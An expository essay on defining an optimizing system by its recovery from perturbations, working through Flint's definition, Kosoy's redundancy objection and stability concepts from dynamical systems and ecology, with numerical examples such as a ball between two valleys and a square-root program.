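# Which perturbations count when an optimizer is defined by its recovery from them

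## What does it mean to define an optimizer by its recovery from perturbation?

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means searching a set of permitted options for the one that minimizes or maximizes a function, called the objective function. Engineers use the word more loosely, so someone who gets more nails out of a factory for the same money has optimized the factory. Researchers in AI safety and the theory of agents commonly use a still looser sense, in which an optimizer is any physical thing or process that reliably drives part of the world into a narrow range of outcomes. A crew of builders does this, and perhaps a tree or a thermostat does too.

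There is no accepted formal definition of optimization in this physical sense. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, writes in its undated wiki page *Defining optimization* that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it but struggle to define it. The group wants a definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their surroundings.

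One way to define an optimizer is as a system that still ends up where it was heading after being disturbed. Such a disturbance is usually called a perturbation, meaning a change to the system that its own undisturbed behaviour would not have produced. The best-known definition of this kind comes from Alex Flint's online essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Testing a system against this definition requires choosing which perturbations to apply, and a system that recovers from one choice may not recover from another.

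### The bottle cap

Flint was responding in part to a problem that the AI researcher Daniel Filan raised in 2018. Filan worried that people might write or train code with an optimizer inside it and not notice, so he wanted a way to detect one by looking at the algorithm. A natural first attempt at a definition is that a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did some other random thing.

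Without a lid, the water in a bottle would evaporate, or spill if somebody knocked the bottle over. With a lid the water stays in, so the lid would count as an optimizer of the water. Filan took this to be plainly wrong. The lid is a rigid object, and any optimizing was done earlier by the people who designed it to keep the water in.

One of the definitions he was criticizing comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of outcomes by preference and a way to count them. It divides the number of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one by the total number of outcomes. A smaller fraction indicates stronger optimization. "Optimization power", in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so an outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

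Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap because he calls something an optimizer only when no better description leaves optimization out, and "rigid object of such-and-such a shape" describes a bottle cap very well. Filan conceded this but was uneasy, because he thought a system that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that its source code makes predictable, should still count as an optimizer. So he added his own liver as a case that Yudkowsky's condition does not exclude. A liver is hard to describe simply, and without one Filan would be dead and his bank balance much lower, yet it seems absurd to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

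Filan suspected that a better theory would have to look at the internal details of the algorithm. Flint instead kept to outward behaviour, but asked whether the system reaches an outcome despite interference rather than how improbable that outcome is. Yudkowsky hints at this idea when he remarks that describing something as an optimizer is useful when we can perturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He meant this as a rule for when an observer should use the word, and Flint made it part of the definition of an optimizing system.

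### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A building site illustrates each part of this definition.

A building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint illustrates the definition. A configuration is one complete arrangement of everything in the chamber, including the crew, and the configuration space is the set of all possible arrangements. The target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint stands in the chamber. The basin of attraction is much larger and contains every arrangement of living builders and usable materials from which the crew, left alone, would finish the house. If someone knocks out a few walls at night, that is a perturbation, and the crew recovers from it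 by rebuilding them in the morning.

An optimizer can recover only from some perturbations. If the atoms in the chamber are scrambled thoroughly enough, no builders remain to repair the damage. Every basin of attraction has a boundary, and Flint says a system pushed past it "dies". Recovery is also limited in time, because the second law of thermodynamics will eventually turn the contents of any sealed chamber into a uniform gas. To handle this, Flint suggests either assuming an external source of power or judging the system only up to some stated time.

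Flint speaks of an optimizing *system*, and rarely of an optimizer, because his definition does not require anyone to say which part does the optimizing. The builders and the bricks, for example, belong to one system. A person trying to make money, together with the economy around them, is also an optimizing system. The person's liver is a necessary part of it, but Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

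### The square-root program

Flint's clearest example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two. The program minimizes the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. It uses gradient descent, a method that repeatedly works out the slope of the function at the current guess and takes a small step downhill. The slope here is 4x(x² − 2) and the step is one thousandth of the slope, so each pass through the loop does this:

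new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The loop starts from a guess of 1, where the slope is −4, so it moves the guess up to 1.004. The next step takes it to about 1.008. After about 1,300 steps, the size of the slope falls below a hundred-millionth and the loop stops, with x at about 1.41421356.

Now interfere. While the loop is running, use a debugger to overwrite the current guess with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, the one after that about 2.84, and the program works its way down to the square root of two from above. Every intermediate number differs from what it would have been, and the answer comes out the same. (Flint writes that it is identical to the last bit if the program has time to converge fully. With the stopping rule he prints, the two answers would differ by about a billionth, depending on the side from which the guess arrives.)

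Most software does not behave like this. Flint observes that overwriting a variable in a running program usually has no effect, crashes the program, or produces a wrong answer. The other variables in his own program show all three outcomes. Overwriting the stored value of the objective changes nothing, because the update never uses it. Setting the step size to 1 instead of 0.001 makes the guess jump back and forth across the answer by ever larger amounts until the program crashes. Replacing the slope with zero just before the program checks it stops the loop at the current guess, however far that is from the answer.

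Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but the printed code tolerates a narrower range of changes, even to the guess itself. If the guess is overwritten with exactly 0, the slope is zero and the program halts there. If it is overwritten with −3, it settles on −√2, which is also a minimum of the function. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows until the numbers overflow. The example still works, but the program is "robust to changes in the estimate" only within a specified range.

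### Three measures, six verdicts

Systems vary in how much perturbation they tolerate, so Flint proposes three measures to go with the definition, including robustness and duality. Robustness is how many dimensions the system can be perturbed along without altering its tendency, and how large a perturbation it can absorb along each. A self-driving car can recover from being shoved to another spot on the road, but not from a change to critical code in its memory. Duality is the extent to which the system splits into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The split is clear for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree.

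A system is retargetable if some microscopic change would give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else. Similarly, changing the 2 in the square-root program's formula to a 3 makes the program find √3. No such tiny change will redirect a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would take the same genetic edit in all of its cells at once.

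The table gives Flint's verdicts on the cases that have since become the standard ones.

| System | Perturbation | Result | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle of water | Put one water molecule outside | It has no tendency to go back in | No |
| Ball in a valley | Change the ball's position or velocity | It still rolls to the bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Ball in a valley, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Also put a barrier in the way | The robot lifts the ball over | Yes, more strongly |
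| Billiard balls in motion | Move one ball | The balls come to rest in a different arrangement | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Nudge its position or velocity | It stays in the new orbit | No |
| Tree | Move soil, strip leaves, cut a branch or even the trunk | It grows on towards full size | Yes |

The bottle also fails because, as Flint sets the case up, the basin and the target set are both "all the water inside", so there is no larger set from which the system could move into the target. Flint treats the ball alone and the ball with a robot as points on a continuous range of robustness. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because flipping a single bit in its code could disable it.

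According to the summary in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen proposed a very similar account of goal-directedness in 2023, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin of attraction. But he restricts the label to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, because we would not intuitively call a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl goal-directed. Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, counts such simple systems as optimizers but focuses on a narrower class, which it calls agents.

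### Fixing a perturbation class

The perturbations in the second column of the table change from row to row. Flint shoves the ball, blocks the ball that has a robot to help it, and prunes the tree. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the verdicts are answers to somewhat different questions, and comparing them properly would mean stating the question each time.

Researchers who study networks such as power grids and food webs have met the same problem. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes up a definition from Alderson and Doyle, who call a property of a system robust when a given set of perturbations leaves it unchanged. Each of these terms has to be specified. "Are bacteria robust?" has no answer until somebody says which bacteria, which property (growth, say, or movement), which changes in temperature or nutrients, and how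 to measure the property's insensitivity to them. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues think that specifying the terms can resolve many of the supposed contradictions in their field. In Flint's definition, the target set supplies the property and arriving there is the measure, but the set of perturbations is not specified.

Call the set that fills it a perturbation class. It takes four choices to fix one.

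Anyone using this definition has to decide what the perturbation changes. It may change the system's present state, as when a hand moves the ball, or how the system moves from then on, as when a wall goes up across the valley. Where the part that steers is separate from the thing steered, the perturbation may fall on either. Flint's "robustness" covers all of these cases, but engineers have separate terms for some of them. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) associates robustness with uncertainty about a system's parameters and uses resilience for its ability to keep working despite outside disturbances and noise, which often includes recovery from extreme events.

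The next decision is how much to change. A centimetre's push and a push over the ridge both change position, but by very different amounts. Whether a change counts as small also depends on how it is measured, since flipping a single bit is a tiny physical change but may completely alter a robot's behaviour.

It also matters when a perturbation comes and how often. The square-root program recovers from one overwrite of its guess in mid-run. An overwrite on every pass through the loop would keep it from ever reaching the answer, and it would never correct an overwrite made after the loop had stopped. The building crew could presumably cope with one night of vandalism, but not with a vandal who removes walls faster than they can build them.

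Finally, the perturbation might be drawn at random from a stated distribution or chosen by an adversary trying to make the system fail. An adversary may find the one bad perturbation among a million harmless ones.

The recovery test is then that *the system recovers to T from every member (or a share p) of class D*. Here T is the target set, D is the perturbation class, and to recover is to end up in T within some stated time after the perturbation. The version with a share p also needs a probability distribution over D, because otherwise the share is undefined. Proverbio and colleagues offer similar definitions, based on the probability that a system under random disturbance preserves a prescribed attractor. "Attractor" is the term in dynamical systems theory for what Flint calls a target set.

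How often the square-root program recovers depends on D, even when the code and T stay the same. Suppose T is the state in which the guess equals √2, to within the program's tolerance, and D consists of overwriting the guess once, mid-run, with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 15. The program recovers every time. If the range is −15 to 15, it recovers half the time, because the negative numbers lead to −√2. If the range is −100 to 100, it recovers about 11 per cent of the time, because most of the numbers are too large in magnitude and crash the program.

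Flint does not say which D to use. He says an optimizing system need not be robust along every dimension. Requiring that would exclude his own example of the ball, which would fail if it were turned into a cube. The billiard table fails, on his account, because it has no robust dimensions. So some robustness is necessary and more of it makes for a stronger optimizing system, but whoever applies the definition has to choose which dimensions to test and how far to push along them. One reviewer of the essay called the clause about perturbations redundant, since a system that is still inside its basin will reach the target set anyway.

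## Does the perturbation clause add anything to having a basin of attraction?

That reviewer was Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. Her argument follows from the definition of a basin: a push from one state in it to another cannot change where the system ends up. Without the clause, she says, what remains is the attractor of dynamical systems theory, which is hardly a new idea. (She also objects that agency requires learning, but that is a separate complaint.)

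In *The ground of optimization*, Flint writes that his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. If the two concepts are the same, then every ball that rolls downhill and stops is an optimizing system. Dovetail is willing to accept that, but *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished online note with a rival proposal, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" because it includes the ball.

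### What an attractor already guarantees

*Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) defines a local attractor as a closed, bounded set of states that the system never leaves once it is there, and that draws in everything starting within some distance of it. The paper also notes that a basin of attraction is always an open set. So wherever the system is on its way to the attractor, any small enough push will leave it inside the basin, without this having to be added as a further requirement.

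A ball on a line makes the point easier to check. Its position is x, and it moves according to

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

where u is a force from outside, zero for the moment. The ball moves as if through treacle, so it has no momentum and its position alone fixes its velocity. The velocity is zero at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. Between 0 and 1 the ball drifts to the right, and beyond 1 it drifts to the left, so from anywhere above 0 it ends up at 1. From anywhere below 0 it ends up at −1. The landscape therefore has two valleys with a ridge between them. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, uses the same equation to explain how ecosystems recover, or fail to.

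Suppose the target set is x = 1 and the ball is resting there. A push of −0.6 puts it at 0.4, and it drifts back. A push of −0.99 puts it at 0.01, and it still drifts back, but much more slowly. A push of −1.2 puts it at −0.2, over the ridge, and it settles at −1. The ball recovers from a single push exactly when the push leaves x above 0, which is the same as leaving it in the basin, so Kosoy is right for this class of perturbations.

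She is right only about changes of state, though, which are easy to confuse with their causes. Meyer separates a system's resistance, which is how little an outside force displaces it, from its ability to recover once displaced. A large tank of water, for example, resists heating because it takes a lot of heat to change its temperature. The capped bottle is resistant in this sense. If the perturbation is "shake the bottle", the water stays inside and the bottle seems to pass. Flint's test puts a molecule outside instead. A definition based on recovery needs a test like that, because shaking leaves the bottle with nothing to recover from.

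The standard concept for single small pushes is Lyapunov stability. A resting state is Lyapunov stable if, for any band around it, however narrow, there is a second band such that a system starting in the second never leaves the first. Meyer points out that the definition doesn't specify how wide the second band is, so Lyapunov stability alone doesn't determine whether a system will survive a push of a given size.

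Nor does Lyapunov stability require the system to come back. A satellite given a tiny nudge stays in an orbit close to its old one, so the orbit as a whole is stable in Lyapunov's sense, but the satellite never returns to it. Flint counts this as a failure. (He later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which looks like a slip. A limit cycle is an isolated loop, and a stable one draws in the paths around it. A satellite's orbit has other closed orbits right next to it.)

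Conversely, a system can recover from every push, and so pass Flint's test, without being Lyapunov stable. One example is a point that moves round a circle in one direction only, slowing to a stop at the top. After a small push back it returns directly, but after a small push forward it travels all the way round before stopping at the top again. It is not Lyapunov stable because even a tiny push can send it to the far side of the circle. Flint's definition is about getting back to the target, not staying near it.

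### Pushes that come before the ball has recovered

If the ball is pushed by −0.6 twice in immediate succession, it goes from 1 to 0.4 to −0.2 and ends up in the wrong valley. If it has time to move back above 0.6 before the second push, that push leaves it above 0 and it recovers. The exact solution of the equation shows that the return from 0.4 to 0.6 takes about 0.54 units of time.

Kosoy's sentence is still true here, since the second push did knock the ball out of the basin. But we can't tell from the basin alone which pairs of pushes will do that, because it also depends on how fast the ball moves inside the basin.

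Suppose the ball is pushed by −0.6 repeatedly, with 1.5 units of time between pushes. It has climbed back to 0.89 when the second push arrives, 0.81 for the third, 0.69 for the fourth and 0.36 for the fifth, which sends it over the ridge. With 2 units between pushes, it never crosses the ridge and keeps moving between about 0.33 and 0.93. The spacing that separates the two outcomes is about 1.83 units. Even when the ball stays on its side of the ridge, it never gets back to x = 1 while the pushes continue. Whether that counts as recovery depends on whether we judge the system during the perturbations or after they have stopped.

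Spacing pushes out does not always help. Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues studied this kind of repeated kick and found that the distance from the resting state to the edge of the basin overestimates the disturbance a system can withstand. They also found that a system can tip over when the kicks become larger and proportionally rarer. For the ball, a push of −0.6 every 2 units of time and a push of −1.2 every 4 units both average −0.3 per unit. The ball withstands the first pattern indefinitely, but a single push of −1.2 puts it over the ridge.

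Two systems can have the same basin of attraction but withstand different perturbations. Krakovská and colleagues reproduce an example with two model fish populations. Both settle at 100 kilotonnes, collapse if they fall below 20, and recover from very small disturbances at the same rate. Removing 24 kilotonnes every six months leaves the first population within its basin but pushes the second out. A definition that mentions only the basin would have to classify both populations the same way.

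### Forces that do not let up

Unlike a push, which moves the ball once, a lasting force keeps acting, and the ball's response depends on how strongly the system's own dynamics pull it back. Between 0 and 1, the rightward pull x − x³ reaches its maximum of 2/(3√3), about 0.385, at x = 1/√3, about 0.577. A steady leftward force weaker than that maximum shifts the resting point but doesn't remove it. With u = −0.2, for instance, the ball rests at 0.88. With u = −0.4, no resting point remains on the right-hand side, and the ball slides across to −1.16.

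The ball slides slowly, however, because near 0.577 the force is only slightly stronger than the pull. It takes about 17 units of time to get from 1 to 0, and if the force stops before then, the ball goes back to 1. A force that ends is therefore equivalent to a single displacement, the one it has produced by the time it stops, and Kosoy's argument applies from the moment it stops. The argument doesn't apply to a force that never ends, because that moment never comes.

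Control theorists have a concept for disturbances that persist, called input-to-state stability. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it by an upper limit on how far the system can be from its resting point at time t:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u| so far)

The first term depends on where the system started and fades to zero over time. The second depends on the strongest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been none, so a limited disturbance causes a limited error. A system with dx/dt = −x + u satisfies this bound because its distance from zero is never more than its starting distance times e⁻ᵗ, plus the largest size of u so far.

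Sontag also gives a counterexample to the redundancy argument, the system dx/dt = −arctan x + u. With no force, it returns to zero from anywhere on the line, so its basin is the whole line and no single push can take it out. But the pull back towards zero never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so a steady force of 2 keeps moving the system to the right at a speed of at least 0.43. The system therefore recovers from every perturbation in D if D contains only single pushes, but not if D contains a steady force of 2.

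The same system does satisfy a weaker condition from Sontag, integral input-to-state stability. This limits the error by the disturbance's accumulated strength, whereas the ordinary condition uses its peak. So the system can recover from a strong force that dies away quickly enough, but may not cope with a moderate one that never ends. A perturbation class described only as "forces up to strength 2" therefore omits how long the forces last, which can determine whether the system recovers.

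The ball with two valleys cannot meet Sontag's condition for x = 1 from every starting point, since it rolls to −1 from half of them. In *Attractors, Input-to-State Stability, and Control Sets*, Colonius and Kliemann use a version that applies only near an attractor, and they study what happens as the permitted range of disturbances grows. Suppose the force can vary freely between −0.3 and 0.3. The ball then settles into a band from about 0.79 to 1.13 and stays there, though it has no resting point. The ridge also becomes a band, from about −0.34 to 0.34, within which a suitable force could steer the ball from any point to any other. Both bands widen as the range of the force grows, and they meet at x = 0.577 when its limits reach ±0.385. Beyond that, a badly timed force can carry the ball out of its valley. Colonius and Kliemann show that, under some technical conditions, attractors in general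 are lost in this way, by merging with a region like the ridge's band.

The number 0.385 is also the ball's intensity of attraction, an older measure of the strongest disturbance that can act on a system indefinitely, in any pattern, without getting it out of its basin. *From Flows to Maps* (Yu and Wang, 2026) shows that, if the system's velocity does not vary too sharply from place to place, the largest push it can withstand at regular intervals, divided by the interval, approaches the intensity as the interval shrinks. So tiny, frequent pushes are in effect a lasting force. The ball roughly fits this pattern even with big pushes, since −0.6 every 1.83 units of time comes to 0.33 per unit, somewhat below 0.385.

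Intensity is not a property of the basin either. Krakovská and colleagues give an example, due to Meyer and McGehee, of two systems that both rest at x = 1 and both have the edge of their basin at x = 0. Between those points, the first moves at speed sin(πx)/π and the second at speed x(1 − x). They return from small displacements at the same rate, but the first reaches a maximum speed of 0.318 and the second only 0.25. Under a constant force of −0.3, the first system still has a resting point, while in the second x decreases without limit.

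### Changes to the laws of motion

A constant u can equally well be treated as a new law, with x − x³ − 0.2 replacing x − x³ when u = −0.2. The relevant concept is then structural stability, which means that every sufficiently small change to a system's laws leaves the same overall pattern of paths, up to continuous stretching and bending. At u = −0.2 the ball has the same pattern as before, with valleys at −1.09 and 0.88 and a ridge at 0.21. By u = −0.4 one valley and the ridge have gone.

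Like Lyapunov stability, structural stability doesn't specify how large a perturbation can be, which Yu and Wang criticize. It guarantees that something like the old attractor persists if the change is small enough, but it does not give the largest change the attractor can withstand.

A second gap matters more for Flint. The surviving attractor is only near the original, but his definition requires a tendency towards the *same* target set. If the target set is exactly x = 1, any lasting force, however weak, makes the ball fail, because it comes to rest slightly to one side. If the target set is everything within 0.25 of 1, the ball passes for steady leftward forces up to about 0.33. The width of T and the membership of D therefore have to be fixed together, since a system can fail merely because T is too narrow.

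### Could a bigger configuration space absorb all this?

Kosoy could reasonably reply that if the force matters, it belongs in the description of the system. Meyer says that the distinction between a variable and a fixed parameter is arbitrary, and that one can always treat a parameter as a variable whose rate of change is zero. For the ball, the state then becomes a point in a plane, with coordinates x and u. The target becomes a curve of resting points, one for each value of u that has a resting point on the right. Switching on a force of −0.2 now moves the state once, in the u direction, to a point inside the curve's basin, while switching on −0.4 moves it to a point outside. Because the lasting force is now a one-off change of state, the perturbation clause is redundant again.

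Flint leans towards this himself. He insists on physically closed systems, described atom by atom, and putting a wall across a valley does not change the laws of physics. On that reading, adding a barrier, turning a ball into a cube and flipping a bit are all changes of state. He says he had not found out whether dynamical systems theory covers systems that settle along some dimensions but not others. Kosoy answers that this is entirely standard, since the attractor is then a lower-dimensional surface in the larger space, as the curve is in the plane.

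But Flint does not describe his own examples this way. He gives the ball alone and the ball with a helpful robot the same basin, every place in the valley where the ball could start, yet he ranks the second system as more robust because it copes with a barrier. Since the basins are the same, only the perturbation clause can explain the difference in robustness. Kosoy could fairly reply that Flint has described the basins too narrowly, and that the robot's should include arrangements with barriers in them. But someone would still have to choose which barriers to include in the basin, and the perturbation clause leaves that same choice open.

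Repeated pushes are harder to account for with a basin alone. Meyer notes that a parameter turned into a variable never drifts back by itself, so it makes no sense to ask how well it recovers between changes. To account for a vandal who removes walls from the building site every night, we would have to include the vandal in the configuration space. We would then be asking whether builders and vandal together end up with a house, which is a question about a basin but no longer involves a perturbation. Meyer observes that disturbances come from processes the model leaves out, so a model that included every process would have no disturbances to be robust against.

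The perturbation clause adds something only when the perturbations include more than single changes of state within the configuration space. Most of Flint's verdicts do not need it. The water molecule outside the bottle, the displaced billiard ball, the nudged satellite and the pruned tree are all single changes of state, so the basin alone is enough to decide each case. The barrier in the valley is the exception, unless the basin already includes valleys with barriers in them.

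## How large must the perturbations be?

A ball in a valley returns after a small push but not after a large enough one. If the pushes are small enough, even a bottle cap passes Flint's test for an optimizer. The system that recovers best from small pushes may also be the one that recovers worst from large ones.

### The capped bottle under small and large changes

A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that a bottle cap keeps its shape. It springs back from a light squeeze, but a squeeze hard enough to crease the plastic changes its shape permanently. If the target set is the cap's normal shape and the perturbation class is light squeezes, the cap meets the definition, because many slightly bent shapes all return to one. The commenter worried that under a definition this easy to satisfy, optimizers would be everywhere. A metal bar would also qualify, because its temperature evens out from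 any starting distribution that doesn't vaporize it.

Flint's verdict that the bottle fails rests on a different target, the water staying inside, and a different perturbation, one molecule moved out.

Another reader of the essay objected that Flint had partly built this failure into his description by making the basin of attraction the same as the target set. She suggested testing the system from every arrangement of the molecules instead, inside the bottle or out. Her example is a bottle in a sealed room with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The molecules outside bounce around the room until each one eventually hits the cap and goes through. This bottle is not an optimizing system if we copy Flint's description of the ordinary bottle, but it is if we test it from the wider set of starting states.

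(No unpowered cap could do this, because it would build up pressure inside the bottle for nothing, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But Flint allows his systems an external source of power. He also told another commenter that a container engineered to evaporate water poured anywhere into it, and condense it in a central area, would be an optimizing system.)

Flint has a reasonable answer to the objection. In *The ground of optimization* he writes that if molecules moved outside did tend to return, the basin would be larger than the target set. So we should find the basin by testing, and his single-molecule test already goes beyond the states he listed. We still have to decide how far out to test. If the perturbations only move water around inside the bottle, the ordinary cap and the one-way cap behave identically. They differ once perturbations can move a molecule anywhere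 in the room, and both fail if a molecule can be moved outside the room.

### A fast system and a tolerant one

The size of the perturbations can also reverse the ranking of two systems that both qualify as optimizers. Suppose two systems each have one variable, x, and a target at x = 0. System A obeys dx/dt = −10x when x is within 0.1 of the target, and system B obeys dx/dt = −0.1x when x is within 10. Neither returns to the target from outside its own range. A therefore recovers faster from perturbations smaller than 0.1, but only B recovers from those between 0.1 and 10.

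| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a push of 0.05 to shrink to 0.001 | 0.39 | 39 |
| Share survived, pushes drawn evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Share survived, pushes drawn evenly from −2 to 2 | 5% | 100% |
| Share survived, pushes drawn evenly from −20 to 20 | 0.5% | 50% |

When both systems can recover from a push, A does so 100 times faster, but B recovers from far more of the larger pushes. They can withstand the same maximum steady force, since each system's strongest pull towards zero is 1.

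Flint calls an optimizing system robust if its basin is "deep and wide", which favours B. If the two systems are drawn as landscapes, B's valley is 100 times as wide and 100 times as deep as A's, while A's is more sharply curved at the bottom. But someone who wanted a thermostat to correct small errors quickly would choose A.

The speed of return is the usual measure for small pushes. Near its target, a system with one variable closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap per unit of time. A system with several variables has several such rates, and the slowest eventually determines how fast it returns. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* defines the characteristic return time as the reciprocal of that rate, which is 0.1 for A and 10 for B.

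For large perturbations, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed a measure based on the volume of the basin of attraction. Basin stability is the share of a chosen region of states, Q, that lies in the basin. It equals the share p in the recovery test when the perturbation class is a single jump to a random point of Q. To estimate it, they draw starting states at random from Q, run the system from each, and take the fraction of runs that reach the target. With 500 runs the standard error is below 0.023, however many variables the system has.

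In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) had already separated the two properties, which he called stability and resilience. As Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* summarizes his terms, stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance and still keep the same relationships between populations. Holling's example is a forest periodically attacked by an insect, the spruce budworm. The budworm is extremely rare between outbreaks, so the forest is highly unstable, but Holling thought this instability gave it enormous resilience. Later ecologists often use "engineering resilience" for the speed of return and "ecological resilience" for the size of disturbance a system can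 absorb.

Under Flint's definition, the budworm forest is an optimizer if the target set includes the whole range of numbers through which the budworm population swings. It is not an optimizer if the target is a fixed number of budworms, because the population moves away from that number even when nobody disturbs the forest.

### Combining speed and size

Adding a time limit to a test with large pushes makes it account for how quickly the system returns. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) defines the "basin-time" as the part of the basin from which the system returns within a set time, and measures the probability that a random push puts the system there.

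Suppose A and B count as recovered once they are within 0.01 of zero, and the pushes are again spread evenly from −2 to 2. With a limit of 5 units of time, A recovers from 5 per cent of the pushes and B from 0.8 per cent, because B has hardly moved by then. B overtakes A when the limit reaches about 23 units, and once it reaches about 53 units, B recovers from every push. So if we follow Flint's suggestion and judge A and B only up to some stated time, which of them is more robust depends on the time we choose.

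Speed matters again if there is more than one push. According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), basin stability predicts a system's chance of staying in its basin under random pushes only if they come less often than once per "independence time", roughly the time the system needs to get back to its attractor. The effect of one push then does not carry over to the next, so the chance of surviving a series of pushes is the chance of surviving one, raised to the power of the number of pushes.

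B recovers from any single push between −8 and 8. If a second push from the same range follows immediately, the two together move B beyond 10 about 14 per cent of the time. The risk disappears if the pushes are far enough apart, but B takes 100 times as long as A to shrink a displacement by the same factor.

### Evidence that the two rankings come apart

A and B are artificial, and in many systems the two measures rise and fall together. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains that, near a broad class of tipping points, systems recover more slowly from small pushes. Ecologists hope to use this slowing as a warning that a system has lost resilience. For the ball with two valleys, both measures fall as a steady force pushes it toward the ridge. With no outside force, the ball returns to its resting place on the right at a rate of 2, and the ridge is a distance of 1 away. With a force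 of −0.2, the rate is 1.32 and the distance 0.67. With −0.38, just short of the force that removes the valley, they are 0.19 and 0.11.

Menck and colleagues give a simple model of the Amazon rainforest in which only one of them changes. C is the share of the land that forest covers. Above a critical level, the forest grows at rate r and dies at rate x:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC

Below the critical level there is too little rain for growth, so only the term −xC remains and the forest disappears. A drier climate raises the critical level, but as long as the forest survives, its resting level, 1 − x/r, and its rate of return from small pushes, r − x, stay the same.

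For instance, if r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest rests at 80 per cent cover and returns from small losses at a rate of 0.8. If the critical level is 10 per cent, the basin spans 90 per cent of the possible range of cover. If drought raises the critical level to 70 per cent, the basin shrinks to 30 per cent of the range, and clearing an eighth of the forest takes it to the edge. Someone who tested only small losses would notice no difference between these two forests.

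The same paper reports simulations of networks of 100 oscillators, each connected to eight others on average, in which the target state is all of them moving in step. Menck and colleagues started from a regular ring and rewired a growing share of the links at random. As the network became more random, the synchronized state was stable against tiny pushes over a wider range of connection strengths, but its basin stability fell exponentially. Neural networks and power grids are more regular than would be best for stability against tiny pushes, and the researchers conjecture that this is because they need to survive large disturbances.

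Kaneko's *On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System* studies ten simple units that all follow the same rule, each mixed at every step with a small part of the group's average. The units settle into patterns that differ in which units move in step. Kaneko started the system from 10,000 random states to see how often each pattern appeared. He then pushed the patterns at random, 1,000 times for each size of push, and counted how often the system returned to the same pattern.

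Patterns with groups of 3, 2, 2 and 2 units and one unit on its own attracted 6.3 per cent of the starting states. The one Kaneko tested recovered from every push up to a size of about 0.01. Patterns with one group of 3 and seven units on their own attracted 42 per cent, but even the tiniest pushes sometimes dislodged the system from them permanently. Kaneko uses "attractor" more loosely than Krakovská and colleagues do. His attractors need only draw in a definite share of all starting states, not every state close to them.

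Flint's question of how large a perturbation the system can absorb may not have a single answer. With a different setting of the rule, Kaneko looked at patterns in which the ten units split into groups of 7 and 3, or 8 and 2. As he increased the size of the pushes, the share of pushes from which the system returned fell almost to zero, then rose again to a second peak at a size of about 0.5.

Recovery rate and basin size can also diverge in living populations. In *Relation Between Stability and Resilience Determines the Performance of Early Warning Signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) compared the recovery rate of laboratory yeast populations with the size of their basins of attraction. The two measures are normally positively correlated, but the researchers found that the correlation could break down when they changed several features of the environment at once.

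### Comparing pushes of different kinds

Flint's measure of robustness combines the number of dimensions along which a system can be perturbed with the size of the perturbation along each, so ranking systems by robustness requires comparing sizes along different dimensions. For his self-driving car, that means comparing a shove along the road with a change to its memory, but metres and flipped bits have no common unit. Flipping a bit takes far less energy than shoving the car, but it may affect the car far more.

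Measuring every perturbation in metres doesn't solve the problem. A light squeeze might shift each of the bottle cap's roughly 10²³ atoms by a tenth of a millimetre, while moving a water molecule out of the bottle might shift three atoms by five centimetres. One natural measure of size is the straight-line distance in configuration space, the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. By that measure, the squeeze is about 30,000 kilometres and the escape about nine centimetres. Another natural measure is the greatest distance any single atom moves, which makes the escape 500 times as large as the squeeze. So it isn't clear whether the cap recovers from a large perturbation and the bottle fails to recover from a small one, or the other way round.

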